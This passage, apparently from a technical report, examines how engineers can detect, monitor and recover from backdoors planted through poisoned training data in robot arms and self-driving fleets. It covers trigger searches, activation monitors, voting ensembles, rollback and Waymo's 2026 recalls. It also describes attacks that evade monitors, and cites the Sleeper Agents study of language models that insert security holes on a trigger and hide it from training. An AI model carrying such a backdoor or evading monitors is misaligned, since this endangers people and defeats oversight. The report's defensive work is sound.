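Comparing the candidate with an incumbent from before the poisoned data arrived is more useful. But engineers often choose training recordings because the incumbent did badly in them, so the two policies should also disagree on many honest recordings. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of the 99,000 honest recordings and on all 1,000 poisoned ones. About one in 21 disagreements would then involve a poisoned recording, compared with one in 84,001 in the shadow-mode example. A reviewer who watched 100 of these clips at random would almost certainly see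 at least one with the trigger, but if she trusted its label, she would conclude that the candidate had corrected an old mistake.

Engineers can automatically detect a plan that goes straight through a stopped van, even if the label marks it as correct, by checking what each plan would hit. Subtler attacks may leave no errors to detect. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested a version whose poisoned images had correct annotations. On a real road, the trigger still made a small ground robot interpret a right turn as a left turn. Someone who checked every label in that dataset would have found no mistakes, and a model that reproduced those labels in a replay would have appeared to work properly.

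The labels can mislead most when the attacker supplies them. A dishonest robot operator can do this, unlike an outsider who stages a scene for Waymo's cars. When labels may come from the attacker, replay testing requires an independent judgement of whether the recorded action was right.

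## Checks aimed at hidden triggers

Engineers can replay training recordings to look for a trigger before the fleet encounters it. They can also put unusual objects into test scenes, try to work out the trigger from the model itself, monitor the policy's internal signals, or train several policies on separate data and compare them. The experiments described below used video games, simulated robots and laboratory robot arms. None used a driving policy or a production fleet.

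### Unusual objects in test scenes

Engineers can take an ordinary simulated scene, add an object that shouldn't matter, and see whether the policy's action changes. For example, a vehicle should brake for a van whether or not the van has a kayak on its roof. This avoids the labelling problem of replay tests because it doesn't require a trustworthy record of the right action.

Suppose the simulator has 1,000 objects and 100 places to put each of them, and just one of these 100,000 combinations activates the backdoor. If engineers run 50,000 tests and draw a combination at random each time, the chance of including the right one is

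1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%.

Keeping a list and never repeating a combination raises this to 50%.

A real search could do much better. A physical trigger usually has to work from more than one position, and if the kayak works in 20 of the 100 places, 50,000 random tests are almost certain to find it. Engineers could also put ten objects in every scene, which would give 500,000 draws and a chance above 99% of finding the kayak even if it works in only one place. However, objects may hide one another, and cluttered scenes are also harder for a clean policy.

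But the number of combinations grows quickly. The upside-down cup backdoor described earlier depended on the cup's orientation, and allowing ten orientations per object would cut the original 39% to about 5%. A trigger that needs two particular objects is even harder to find, because 1,000 objects form 499,500 pairs, not counting the different positions they could be in.

Once a test includes the trigger, the failure is fairly easy to confirm. Suppose a robot arm fails 5% of its ordinary trials, so 50,000 tests produce about 2,500 ordinary failures. Engineers can rerun each failed test up to three times and drop it as soon as it passes. If ordinary failures are independent from run to run, this takes about 2,600 extra trials and leaves less than one of them on average, while failures caused by a backdoor that works nearly every time would remain. Someone still has to inspect the remaining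 failures, since an object that blocks the gripper will also cause the same failure on every run.

### Searching with feedback

Random tests make no use of earlier results. A guided search concentrates on variations of whatever has already made the policy do worse.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to backdoors whose trigger is a sequence of movements. In one of its simulated contests, a humanoid fails when its opponent moves in a particular way. The defender has a simulator but can't see the policy's weights. The search tries an opponent's movement, simulates what follows and scores the result by how badly the policy does. It then picks either a completely new movement or one that is closer to the highest-scoring movement so far than to any other it has tried. This builds a tree of sequences, and the search replays the highest-scoring ones to confirm that they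 reliably cause the failure.

The method found triggers in more than 99% of attempts on the humanoid task. In a simulated wireless network with a stealthy trigger, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points.

Feedback helps the search only if a nearly correct trigger makes the policy perform somewhat worse. If the backdoor does nothing until the whole sequence is complete, a guided search is little better than a random one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss unlikely triggers, and suggest repeating it with different random starting points. Attackers who make a trigger work across a range of distances and angles may help the defender, because a partly hidden kayak that sometimes works provides feedback to guide the search.

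A search can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. One control in *Plan2Cleanse* was the backdoored policy playing without its trigger, which shows only that ordinary play doesn't cause false alarms. A stricter control is to search a clean policy just as hard. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method that trains a second policy to provoke failures, included this control and found no triggers in clean agents. With backdoored agents, the chance that a single search would identify the trigger was as low as 11.6% for a simulated ant and 36.6% for a humanoid, so the method had to search many randomised environments in parallel. At 11.6% each, 25 independent searches would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Some confusion between planted and accidental faults is acceptable at a release gate, since a movement that reliably makes a robot fall is worth fixing either way.

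### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

The best-known early method for working backwards from a model to its trigger is Neural Cleanse, from 2019, which was designed for image classifiers. For each class t, it looks for a small alteration that makes the classifier assign almost any image to t. It does this by choosing a mask m (which pixels to change) and a pattern Δ (what to put there) that minimise

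loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the classifier and λ sets how strongly the method prefers small masks. Suppose nine of ten classes need changes to about 100 pixels, while the tenth needs only nine. The tenth is suspicious, because a backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class.

Neural Cleanse did poorly when *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to policies that play Atari games. In Breakout, a backdoored policy averaged 445 points without the trigger and 33 with it. After treatment, it averaged 253 without the trigger and 23 with it. Yu and colleagues blame inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger.

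SHINE, a later method for game-playing policies, reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy. It raised the triggered Breakout score to 571 in the same comparison, although the reconstruction took 4.8 hours and the retraining almost two more. It worked less well on triggers made up of a sequence of events. Its results may also be hard to repeat. Chen and colleagues used SHINE's official code and corresponded with its first author, but could not match its published performance on Atari.

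Some evidence also comes from physical robots. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested two newer reconstruction methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on robots that had to grasp a can, lift a cube, pull out a tissue and shake hands. The trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the camera's view. The table gives averages over the four tasks, with 30 trials of each, for two policies. Bera, the researchers' own method, doesn't reconstruct the trigger.

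| Defence | Attack success: OpenVLA / DexGraspVLA | Clean performance: OpenVLA / DexGraspVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% / 93% | 83% / 88% |
| UNICORN | 75% / 68% | 73% / 77% |
| BTI-DBF | 62% / 53% | 75% / 79% |
| Bera | 5% / 8% | 80% / 86% |

Neither reconstruction method would make these robots safe to use. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the methods, since they weren't designed for robots and a competing team adapted them.

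Robot policies are harder to examine this way because they don't choose from a fixed list of classes. A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, but a vehicle with 100 possible levels each for steering and acceleration has 10,000 possible actions at every step and 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. The attacker's sequence may also vary with the starting position, because an arm has to move differently to reach the same bin from the left than from the right.

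Defenders also have no obvious standard for how small a pattern must be to count as suspicious. Neural Cleanse compares each class with the others, but a defender who looks for any pattern that changes a robot's movement has no such comparison to make. Clean networks can also react badly to small, carefully chosen patterns, so finding one doesn't prove that anybody planted it.

Engineers can make the problem more manageable by listing the outcomes they fear most, such as the gripper opening in mid-air or the vehicle failing to brake for a stopped van, and then searching for a small change to the camera image that causes each one. When the harmful action is a single step, this search is close to the classifier problem. It would miss a backdoor whose effect isn't on the list, such as making an arm competently carry the wrong object to the wrong place.

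Knowing the trigger makes repair much easier. *TMT* (2026) describes a preliminary method in which a copy of the backdoored policy controls two versions of the same simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without, but sees only the clean version. A second copy learns to produce the same actions in both. Against three backdoors, this raised success in triggered scenes from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and changed success in ordinary scenes by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, engineers must find the trigger first, because the method requires putting it into the scene.

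### Reading internal signals

A monitor can check for signs that a backdoor has activated even if the trigger is unknown. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) reports an early experiment with the game Breakout, in which a trigger that blended into the game still produced distinct activity inside the policy's network. The paper proposes training a classifier on activity from clean play and raising an alarm when new activity looks abnormal.

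Yu and colleagues monitor the policy's outputs instead. At each step, their method measures how far the probabilities of the available actions are from their usual values:

drift = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)².

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean play. Backdoored policies reportedly drift even when no trigger is present. If that held for robots, a release test could expose a backdoor without including the trigger.

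That would be very useful, but there are reasons to doubt it. The backdoor made the drift scores more spread out in single-player games but unusually concentrated in one two-player game, so engineers would need to know which pattern to expect. Ordinary retraining also changes a policy's action probabilities, and Yu and colleagues say the method may need recalibrating after an update. Every policy tested at a release gate has just been updated, so this could be needed for each release. The detection threshold is the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 would cause a false alarm.

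#### Masking suspicious parts of an image

Bera, the most successful method in the table above, works on the camera image. A vision-language-action model divides each image into patches and represents every patch as a list of numbers called a token. From clean, successful attempts, Bera estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the tokens. It then calculates

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

for each new token b, and treats a high value as abnormal. It also finds the patches that receive the most attention in the later layers of the network, because Li, Fu and colleagues observed that triggers attract attention there. Bera masks the patches that meet both conditions, fills them in from the rest of the picture, and gives the repaired image to the policy.

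Clean performance fell by about two percentage points on each model, but with 120 trials per figure, the margin of error for the difference is around nine points. The loss could therefore be zero or large enough to matter. Stopping the attack didn't always allow the model to complete its task. DexGraspVLA completed 74% of its tasks with the trigger present and 86% without it.

The checkerboard was relatively easy to remove, but a red bottle cap, which looked more natural in the scene, was harder. Li, Fu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate or delay. Clean performance partly makes up for the missing false-alarm rate, because it includes the effect of any unnecessary repairs, but an operator would also want to know how often the robot acts on an altered image. Filling in a patch of blank table does no harm, but on a road the same repair might remove a pedestrian from the image.

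#### A monitor that worked until the trigger changed

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also repairs images but first tests whether the repair is necessary. At each layer of the network, it estimates how uncertain the model is about every part of the image. In the two backdoors studied, the trigger made this uncertainty unusually uniform. When the combined score leaves its normal range, the monitor hides small regions one at a time. If hiding one brings the score back to normal, the monitor fills in that region and continues. If none does, it stops and reports the problem.

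In simulation, the monitor detected 1,989 of 2,000 attempts with the *BadVLA* trigger and all 2,000 with the other trigger. It raised no false alarms in either set of 2,000 clean attempts. Success rates on clean attempts stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of the undefended policy's.

On a real arm, a purple block was the trigger:

| Task | Unpoisoned policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Trigger and monitor |
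|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries into a bowl | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Stacking blocks | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The monitor restored most of the lost performance. The strawberry task also shows that a backdoor on a physical robot can have obvious side effects. An operator whose old policy succeeded 26 times in 30 would probably not release one that succeeded 17 times.

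Other researchers got much worse results with different triggers. *TMT* tested the same monitor on tasks that had not been used to calibrate it. The monitor still caught every *BadVLA* attempt, but with GoBA, the attack that redirects the arm to a different goal, it caught only 18% and raised false alarms in 51% of ordinary attempts. In a test of GoBA on a real arm, it caught none. These results come from a competitor's version of the monitor. Fu and colleagues also exclude triggers that blend in with the task from their claims, but an attacker can choose such a trigger.

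#### Detecting backdoors on unfamiliar tasks

The detector in *TMT* has two parts, both of which learn from attempts without a trigger. The first learns what normal image and instruction tokens look like, given those from the previous decision. The second learns how tokens normally change from one layer of the network to the next. If Hₗ is the set of tokens at layer l, it predicts the change

(Hₗ₊₁ − Hₗ)/σₗ,

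where σₗ is the normal scale of changes at that layer. Large prediction errors are suspicious. An alarm from either part flags the attempt.

The researchers calibrated the detector on three simulated LIBERO tasks and tested it on the others. In a second version, they calibrated it on all the tasks. The last column of the table applies the false-alarm rates to a fleet of 96 arms, the size of the phone-packaging fleet. If each arm makes one attempt a minute for eight hours, the fleet makes 46,080 attempts a day.

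| Backdoor | Tasks | Triggered attempts detected | Ordinary attempts flagged | Average delay, in decisions | False alarms per fleet day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Unfamiliar | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 260 |
| GoBA | Unfamiliar | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 3,950 |
| DropVLA | Unfamiliar | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 | 0 observed, possibly up to 550 |
| *BadVLA* | Familiar | 100% | 1.6% | 0 | 740 |
| GoBA | Familiar | 95.4% | 0.6% | 3.12 | 280 |
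| DropVLA | Familiar | 100% | 1.25% | 2.43 | 580 |

The false-alarm rates differ between attacks because each attack produces a different policy. The "up to 550" comes from applying the rule of three to the roughly 250 ordinary attempts that the percentages imply for that test.

Even 260 alarms a day would be a lot if each stopped an arm until somebody checked it. If the trigger appeared once a day, only about one alarm in 260 would be real. Vehicles would need a far lower false-alarm rate. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the illustrative fleet drives for 86 million seconds a day. A monitor that checks once a second would have to raise a false alarm less than once in about nine million checks to keep the total below ten a day.

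The delay matters most with DropVLA, which makes the gripper open. The alarm sounds nearly six decisions later on average, and by then the arm may already have dropped what it was holding. These averages leave out the attempts that the detector missed.

The results on unfamiliar tasks depend on the detector's second part, which monitors a single pair of adjacent layers. It chooses that pair only after the first part has flagged a suspicious attempt on a familiar task and further statistical checks have confirmed it. Until then, the detector would have to rely on its first part, which alone caught only 0.57% of GoBA attempts and 15.2% of DropVLA attempts on unfamiliar tasks. An attacker who strikes first on an unfamiliar task would therefore have a good chance of going unnoticed.

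The researchers also tested GoBA on a real arm. When an aubergine was present, the arm picked up a knife instead of the carrot it had been told to fetch. They trained the detector on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 attempts per task. It caught every triggered attempt and raised no false alarms. But a general-purpose anomaly detector did equally well, though the same method caught fewer than 1% of GoBA attempts on unfamiliar tasks in the main simulation. The physical test was probably too easy to show which detector is better.

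These monitors may be more useful before release than in service. Suppose engineers ran the detector over the 100,000 training recordings in the earlier replay example, 1,000 of which contained the trigger. At its detection and false-alarm rates for GoBA on familiar tasks, it would flag about 950 triggered recordings and 590 ordinary ones, so roughly three in five alarms would be real. A reviewer could watch all 1,540 flagged recordings in about 26 hours. Nobody has shown that the rates would carry over to recordings, and the engineers would need some trusted attempts to calibrate the detector.

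### Attackers who know about the monitor

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can try to train a backdoor that avoids it. Fu and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training backdoored policies to keep their internal measurements close to normal. The monitor detected all 50 triggered attempts at each of two strengths of this constraint, and raised no false alarms in 50 clean attempts.

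This is encouraging but weak evidence. By the rule of three, no misses in 50 attempts could still mean a miss rate of up to 6%, and a more determined attacker might find a better method. Fu and colleagues don't claim that their monitor can withstand such an attacker. Yu and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, and neither *TMT* nor Li, Fu and colleagues report a test of this kind.

The attacker in that test controlled the policy's training. An attacker who can only contribute recordings to a fleet would find it much harder to shape the policy's internal signals, so the monitors may work better against that kind of attacker than against a dishonest model supplier.

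### Training separate policies and letting them vote

Partition-and-vote training protects against informed attackers by limiting each recording's influence. Engineers divide the training data into, say, 50 groups and train a separate model on each. The models then vote on what to do in each scene.

Suppose 38 models vote to brake and 12 to continue. Each poisoned recording belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the leading option and add one to its rival, which narrows the gap by two. The number of poisoned recordings that the vote can tolerate is therefore about

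(n₁ − n₂)/2 = (38 − 12)/2 = 13,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two highest vote counts. After 12 changes, braking still wins by 26 to 24. After 13 the vote is tied, and the result depends on the rule for breaking ties.

This holds for any trigger, including one designed by an attacker who knows the method. The engineers must assign each recording to a group by a fixed rule that depends only on that recording. If they filled the groups in order, one extra recording could move every later one into a different group. The models must also share no other poisoned source. Robot policies usually start from a large pretrained model, and a backdoor there could survive the later training and appear in all 50 models.

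One dishonest operator could supply far more than thirteen recordings, so engineers can group the data by robot instead. If all of a robot's episodes go to the same group, a dishonest operator with one robot can change only one vote, however many episodes that robot contributes. The vote would then tolerate about 13 poisoned robots. Grouping by robot helps less against an outsider who shows the same van to cameras on many vehicles, but grouping by city might help in that case.

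But each model learns from much less data. With fifty groups, each model would have fewer than 200 phone-packaging episodes. Total training time might not increase much, because every training set is small, but the models would probably be worse. Rare hazards are the biggest problem. If the fleet has recorded a hazard only 20 times, at least 30 of the 50 models were trained without an example of it, and they can outvote the others. The method can't distinguish 13 poisoned recordings from 13 genuine recordings of something unusual, so it loses part of the benefit of learning from a fleet's rare experiences.

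Running 50 models on a vehicle may also be impractical. *TMT* left two older detectors out of its real-arm experiment because they had to run the policy several times per decision, which took too long.

Voting is harder still when the output is a continuous movement, because two models rarely produce exactly the same plan. Averaging the plans can be dangerous, because if half the models steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average goes straight into it. For a single quantity such as braking strength, the median is safer, since it stays within the range of the unpoisoned models' values as long as fewer than half the models are poisoned. But taking separate medians for steering and speed can combine parts of two plans that don't work together.

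Engineers could instead sort plans into categories such as braking, continuing and turning, and have the models vote on the category. They would still have to choose a plan within the winning category, and a poisoned model might have produced it. The vote must also be secure at every step. The winning category may lead by 26 votes for most of a robot arm's task but by only four when the arm lets go of a glass. Two poisoned groups could then be enough to produce a tie.

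A release gate could use a simpler version without voting on the vehicle. Engineers would train five policies, each on data from a different city, and replay the candidate's training recordings through all of them. If the poisoned recordings came from one city, the four policies trained elsewhere should plan to brake for the van with the kayak, while the candidate plans to drive on. This would provide the independent check that replay testing otherwise lacks. Unfamiliar local roads would also cause harmless disagreements, so people would still have to review the results. If the attacker had contributed recordings in every city, all five policies might contain the backdoor and agree with the candidate.

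## Rollback and other ways to limit harm after release

If a backdoored policy passes every release gate and a vehicle running it drives into a van, engineers can roll the fleet back to an earlier software version. Rollback can be quick because the old software already exists and engineers don't need to understand the fault first. But a fleet that learns from its own data stores the effects of bad recordings in several places, and reinstalling an old policy corrects only one of them.

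| What may need reverting | What can happen if the operator leaves it |
|---|---|
| The installed weights | Machines keep running the faulty policy |
| The training data | The next policy learns the same behaviour again |
| Later models derived from those weights or data | A new policy, simulator or labelling model inherits the fault |
| Shared maps and settings | The restored policy acts on a bad map, or on settings written for its successor |

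### How a machine returns to an earlier version

Many devices have two storage slots for their software. The machine runs from slot A while it downloads an update into slot B. It verifies the signature, waits until it is parked, and restarts from slot B. A health check then tests whether the computer has started properly, the cameras are sending data, and the policy produces plans on time. If the check fails, the machine restarts from slot A without needing a network connection.

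Automatic rollback after a failed health check works well against an update that crashes the computer, but it does little against a backdoor, because a backdoored policy starts normally and passes the check. A system with two storage slots also keeps only one earlier version, which the next download overwrites, so going back two releases requires a fresh download.

Rollback also conflicts with a common security measure, since many devices refuse to install anything older than their current software. Old software often has known security holes but may still have a valid signature, so an attacker could otherwise send a vehicle a genuine old version and exploit them. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals* cites both the European standards organisation ETSI, which describes an anti-rollback policy to prevent such downgrades, and NIST, which wants authorised people to be able to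 return a device to a previous version.

To satisfy both, the device must distinguish an operator's rollback from an attacker's. Uptane, a standard for securing software updates to vehicles, does this with a release counter for each software image. A vehicle's computer rejects an image with a lower counter than the installed one. According to *exceptional operations*, part of Uptane's documentation, an operator reinstalls an older image by increasing its counter in newly signed records. If the faulty version has counter 42 and the last good one has 41, engineers can sign the good version again with counter 43. Vehicles will then accept it and reject the faulty one.

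Engineers sign these records with keys kept offline, out of reach of anyone who breaks into the update server. The documentation describes this method as more cumbersome but recommends it as more secure. A fleet could lose hours if the person with the keys is asleep, so an operator should rehearse the procedure and have a faster way to take vehicles out of service.

Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a more flexible design, with a security counter that is separate from the version number. Developers increase the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw, and the device accepts an older image with the same counter value, so ordinary updates are easy to undo. But if the last clean policy came out before the latest security fix, the device will reject it. Engineers can avoid this by packaging the policy's weights separately from the rest of the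 software, provided they have tested the old weights with the newer software.

### From the first report to a confirmed fix

Suppose a new version is running on 400 of the illustrative fleet's 4,000 vehicles, and the rest are about to receive it, when one of the 400 hits a stopped van. The operator will notice the crash immediately, but a less obvious fault could take much longer to find.

To find the cause of the crash, engineers need to know which policy, map and settings the vehicle was using and whether remote staff had advised it. They can then replay the seconds before the crash through both the new version and the old one. If only the new version fails to brake, the update is the likely cause. This may take hours, and the operator should stop further installs without waiting for the answer, because a pause causes little disruption. Some of the 3,600 vehicles may already have the new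 version in their spare slot, ready for the next restart, so the operator has to cancel those installations as well as the downloads. Tesla cancelled pending installations in 2021 within hours of the first complaints.

The 400 vehicles that already run the new version are harder to deal with. The operator can restrict where they drive, disable a function or take them off the road until they have reverted to the previous version. A vehicle should stop before it replaces its policy, and unless it has a separate system for stopping safely, the suspect policy has to drive it to a parking space.

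Stopping every vehicle at once can also be dangerous. Waymo's vehicles stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during power outages in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis*. After a single crash, it may be safer to let most vehicles finish their trips. If several vehicles crash within an hour, someone may be presenting the trigger deliberately, and an immediate stop is probably worth the gridlock.

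Some vehicles won't receive the order. If 5% of the 400 are in underground car parks or have lost their connection, 20 vehicles could start driving again with the faulty version. The operator can prevent this by requiring every vehicle to get permission before each driverless trip, but a network failure would then keep healthy vehicles off the road too.

To confirm the rollback, the operator needs each vehicle to report the version it is running, because some installations will have failed. The operator also needs evidence that the fault is gone. If an accidental fault used to appear once per million miles, three million miles without a recurrence would show with 95% confidence that it is now rarer than that. The illustrative fleet drives that far in five days. For a backdoor, miles without a recurrence are weak evidence, because the attacker may have stopped triggering it. Replaying the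 crash scene with the trigger in it is a much better test.

### Restricting service when no fix is ready

An operator can limit harm even without a corrected version to install, as Waymo's recalls of 2026 show. On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes that kept all 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

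The policy could still misjudge deep water, but it was less likely to encounter it. NHTSA called this an interim remedy and required Waymo to describe the actual remedy in an amended report. Waymo was still developing that remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The wider pause suggests Waymo no longer considered the April restrictions sufficient.

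Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones lasted much longer:

| 2026 | What Waymo's vehicles did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six incidents | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes |
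| 16–29 June | No new incident reported | Waymo updated the software, and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
| November | Three vehicles entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers events up to June, shows why the April measures may not have prevented the May incidents. In Phoenix, vehicles had failed to recognise signs at closed ramps. In the Bay Area, they crossed into closed lanes from the adjacent lane, and one possible cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An operator who restores service after fixing one cause of vehicles entering closed areas can easily leave another unfixed.

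Waymo began letting vehicles back onto freeways four days before the last vehicle had the new software. This is safe if only updated vehicles can return, and a system that grants permission for each trip could enforce that rule by checking the vehicle's software version.

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that after the November incidents, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other US markets. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, again without a finished remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed a second recall that day, over police directing traffic at junctions, and had completed the update for that fault on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles,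 its whole driverless fleet.

The June fix may have been inadequate, or a later update may have introduced a new fault. Either way, the ban came four and a half months after Waymo returned to freeways, so an operator needs to keep checking long after a fix seems to have worked. California will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. In the meantime, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

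A restriction is useful when engineers know roughly where the danger is. Forecasters can predict heavy rain, and road agencies plan many closures in advance, but a van carrying a kayak could be parked anywhere. After an unexplained crash, engineers may have to stop using the policy to be certain of avoiding the trigger.

### Why the previous version may not be clean

In the earlier shadow-mode example, poisoned recordings entered the training data in March. Suppose the operator has released a new policy every month since, and the attacker first uses the trigger in September. Rolling back to the August version, or even to the April version, reinstalls the same backdoor.

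The crash recording probably contains the trigger, so engineers can replay it through every archived version and find the earliest one that fails to brake. If March's version brakes and April's doesn't, the poisoned data probably arrived between them. Engineers should run the scene several times with small variations, because the backdoor may have been weaker at first. If the April version fails in only 30% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure is about 17% with five runs and 3% with ten.

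A March version that brakes for this van could still contain a second backdoor with a different trigger. If the poison was in a pretrained model that every version started from, there may be no clean version. The fleet also loses more fixes the further back it rolls. A Waymo vehicle that returned to its May 2026 software would lose the June improvements for construction zones, so an operator may have to restrict service as well as roll back.

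Retraining on the same data after a rollback can restore the backdoor. In a fleet that updates continuously, like the AgiBot robots, machines that reverted could soon load another poisoned policy unless engineers also stopped the training.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Training on new, clean data may not remove the planted behaviour. The best-known evidence for this comes from language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

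They also tried adversarial training, in which they looked for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. This tended to make backdoored models better at recognising their real trigger, so the behaviour became harder to find. The same could happen with a fleet. If engineers know only that the policy hits vans with something on the roof, and train it on vans with ladders and blue kayaks, it might learn to brake for those but still hit vans carrying the striped orange kayak that is the real trigger.

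Backdoors also largely survived clean training in the robot experiments described earlier. An and colleagues measured the biggest reduction on LIBERO-Goal, where 10,000 steps cut the attack success rate by only about a third. If every further 10,000 steps removed the same proportion, it would take six rounds to bring the rate below 10%. This extrapolates from one measurement, and the decline could just as well level off.

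In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled training and used that control to plant the backdoor. Attacks through poisoned recordings may be less persistent. *TMT*'s results showed that repair is more promising once engineers have identified the trigger.

### Tracing the damage and retraining

To find out what else the poisoned data has affected, engineers need a record of each model's starting weights, its training recordings, and any other models that produced its labels or simulated scenes. They can then list every model trained on a suspect recording, followed by every model that used any of those. Without these records, they may have to treat every model trained after March as suspect.

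The safest repair is to retrain without the suspect data, starting from weights that predate it. Engineers may not know which recordings are poisoned, so they will probably have to discard everything from a particular robot, contributor or place. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 recordings contain the trigger, and engineers remove 20,000 that include 950 of them. The remaining 50 make up 0.06% of the data, far below the 1% that was the smallest share needed in the robot attacks described earlier. That doesn't guarantee safety, because the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. Discarding so much data could also remove the fleet's only examples of some rare hazard.

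Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without full retraining. One exact method uses separate models trained on separate groups of data, like the voting models described earlier. If a poisoned recording is in one of 50 groups, engineers delete it and retrain only that group's model, which is about 2% of the work. If the attacker's recordings are spread across all 50 groups, engineers have to retrain every model, which takes as much work as full retraining.

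Approximate unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead, for example by training the model to do worse on the data it should forget. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they did not remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. Like retraining, unlearning requires the operator to identify the bad recordings. Retraining is slower, but it is the better choice for a machine that can injure people, and the fleet can run a restricted service in the meantime.

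### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a set of machines that the operator keeps on an older version after a release. If the illustrative fleet holds back 10%, an attack on the new version can affect 3,600 vehicles instead of 4,000. The other 400 are protected only if their older version is clean.

If releases come every four weeks and the holdback group stays one release behind, the group's 400 vehicles receive the first poisoned version four weeks after the others. If the attacker is equally likely to strike at any time in the following year, the chance that the group is still clean when the attack comes is 4/52, or about 8%. Keeping the group six releases behind raises this to 46%, but those vehicles would lack almost six months of improvements, including any safety fixes that engineers hadn't adapted to the old version. Holding vehicles back may be indefensible when a release corrects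 a known danger. Waymo's June remedy went to every vehicle capable of driverless operation.

A holdback group therefore gives little direct protection against a patient attacker, but it has other uses. It makes a sudden rollback less risky, because the operator knows that the older version still works with current maps and hardware if 400 vehicles drove with it yesterday. The operator could also run the older policy in shadow mode on the other 3,600 vehicles. If the older policy would have braked for a van and the newer one didn't, the recording wouldn't prevent a crash, but it would help engineers determine the cause.

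### Motion limits outside the policy

A separate safety system can stop some harmful actions without anyone knowing the trigger. For instance, it can require a vehicle always to be able to stop within the clear distance ahead:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where v is the vehicle's speed, t is the system's reaction time, a is its strongest reliable braking and d is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. At 30 miles an hour, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 16 metres. A policy that brakes more gently, at 4 metres per second squared, starts at about 22 metres, so the safety system would rarely interfere with normal driving. If the policy ignored the van with the kayak, the system would take over at 16 metres and, if its measurements were accurate, stop just in time.

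The system has to measure the distance independently. If it relies on a perception model trained on the same poisoned recordings as the policy, both may miss the van. Waymo's June remedy included slowing down when the vehicle detects that it may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible extra precaution, but it can fail along with the policy because failure to recognise construction zones was part of the original problem.

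The system could also brake hard for no reason. If it did so once every 100,000 miles, the illustrative fleet would have six such events a day, and some could cause rear-end collisions. A lower speed limit avoids sudden braking and makes crashes less severe, since a vehicle at 20 miles an hour has 44% of the kinetic energy it has at 30. But trips take longer, and passengers may not accept that permanently.

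Limits like these miss any harmful action that stays within them:

| Planted behaviour | Limit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle keeps its speed towards a stopped van | Must be able to stop within the clear distance | Prevents or softens the crash |
| Vehicle turns left in front of an oncoming car | Same rule | May react too late, because the other car is moving too |
| Vehicle passes a stopped school bus at 5 miles an hour | Maximum speed | No effect |
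| Arm opens its gripper in mid-air | Gripper may open only close to a surface | Prevents the drop |
| Arm picks up a knife instead of a carrot | Maximum speed and force | No effect, except that the arm moves gently |

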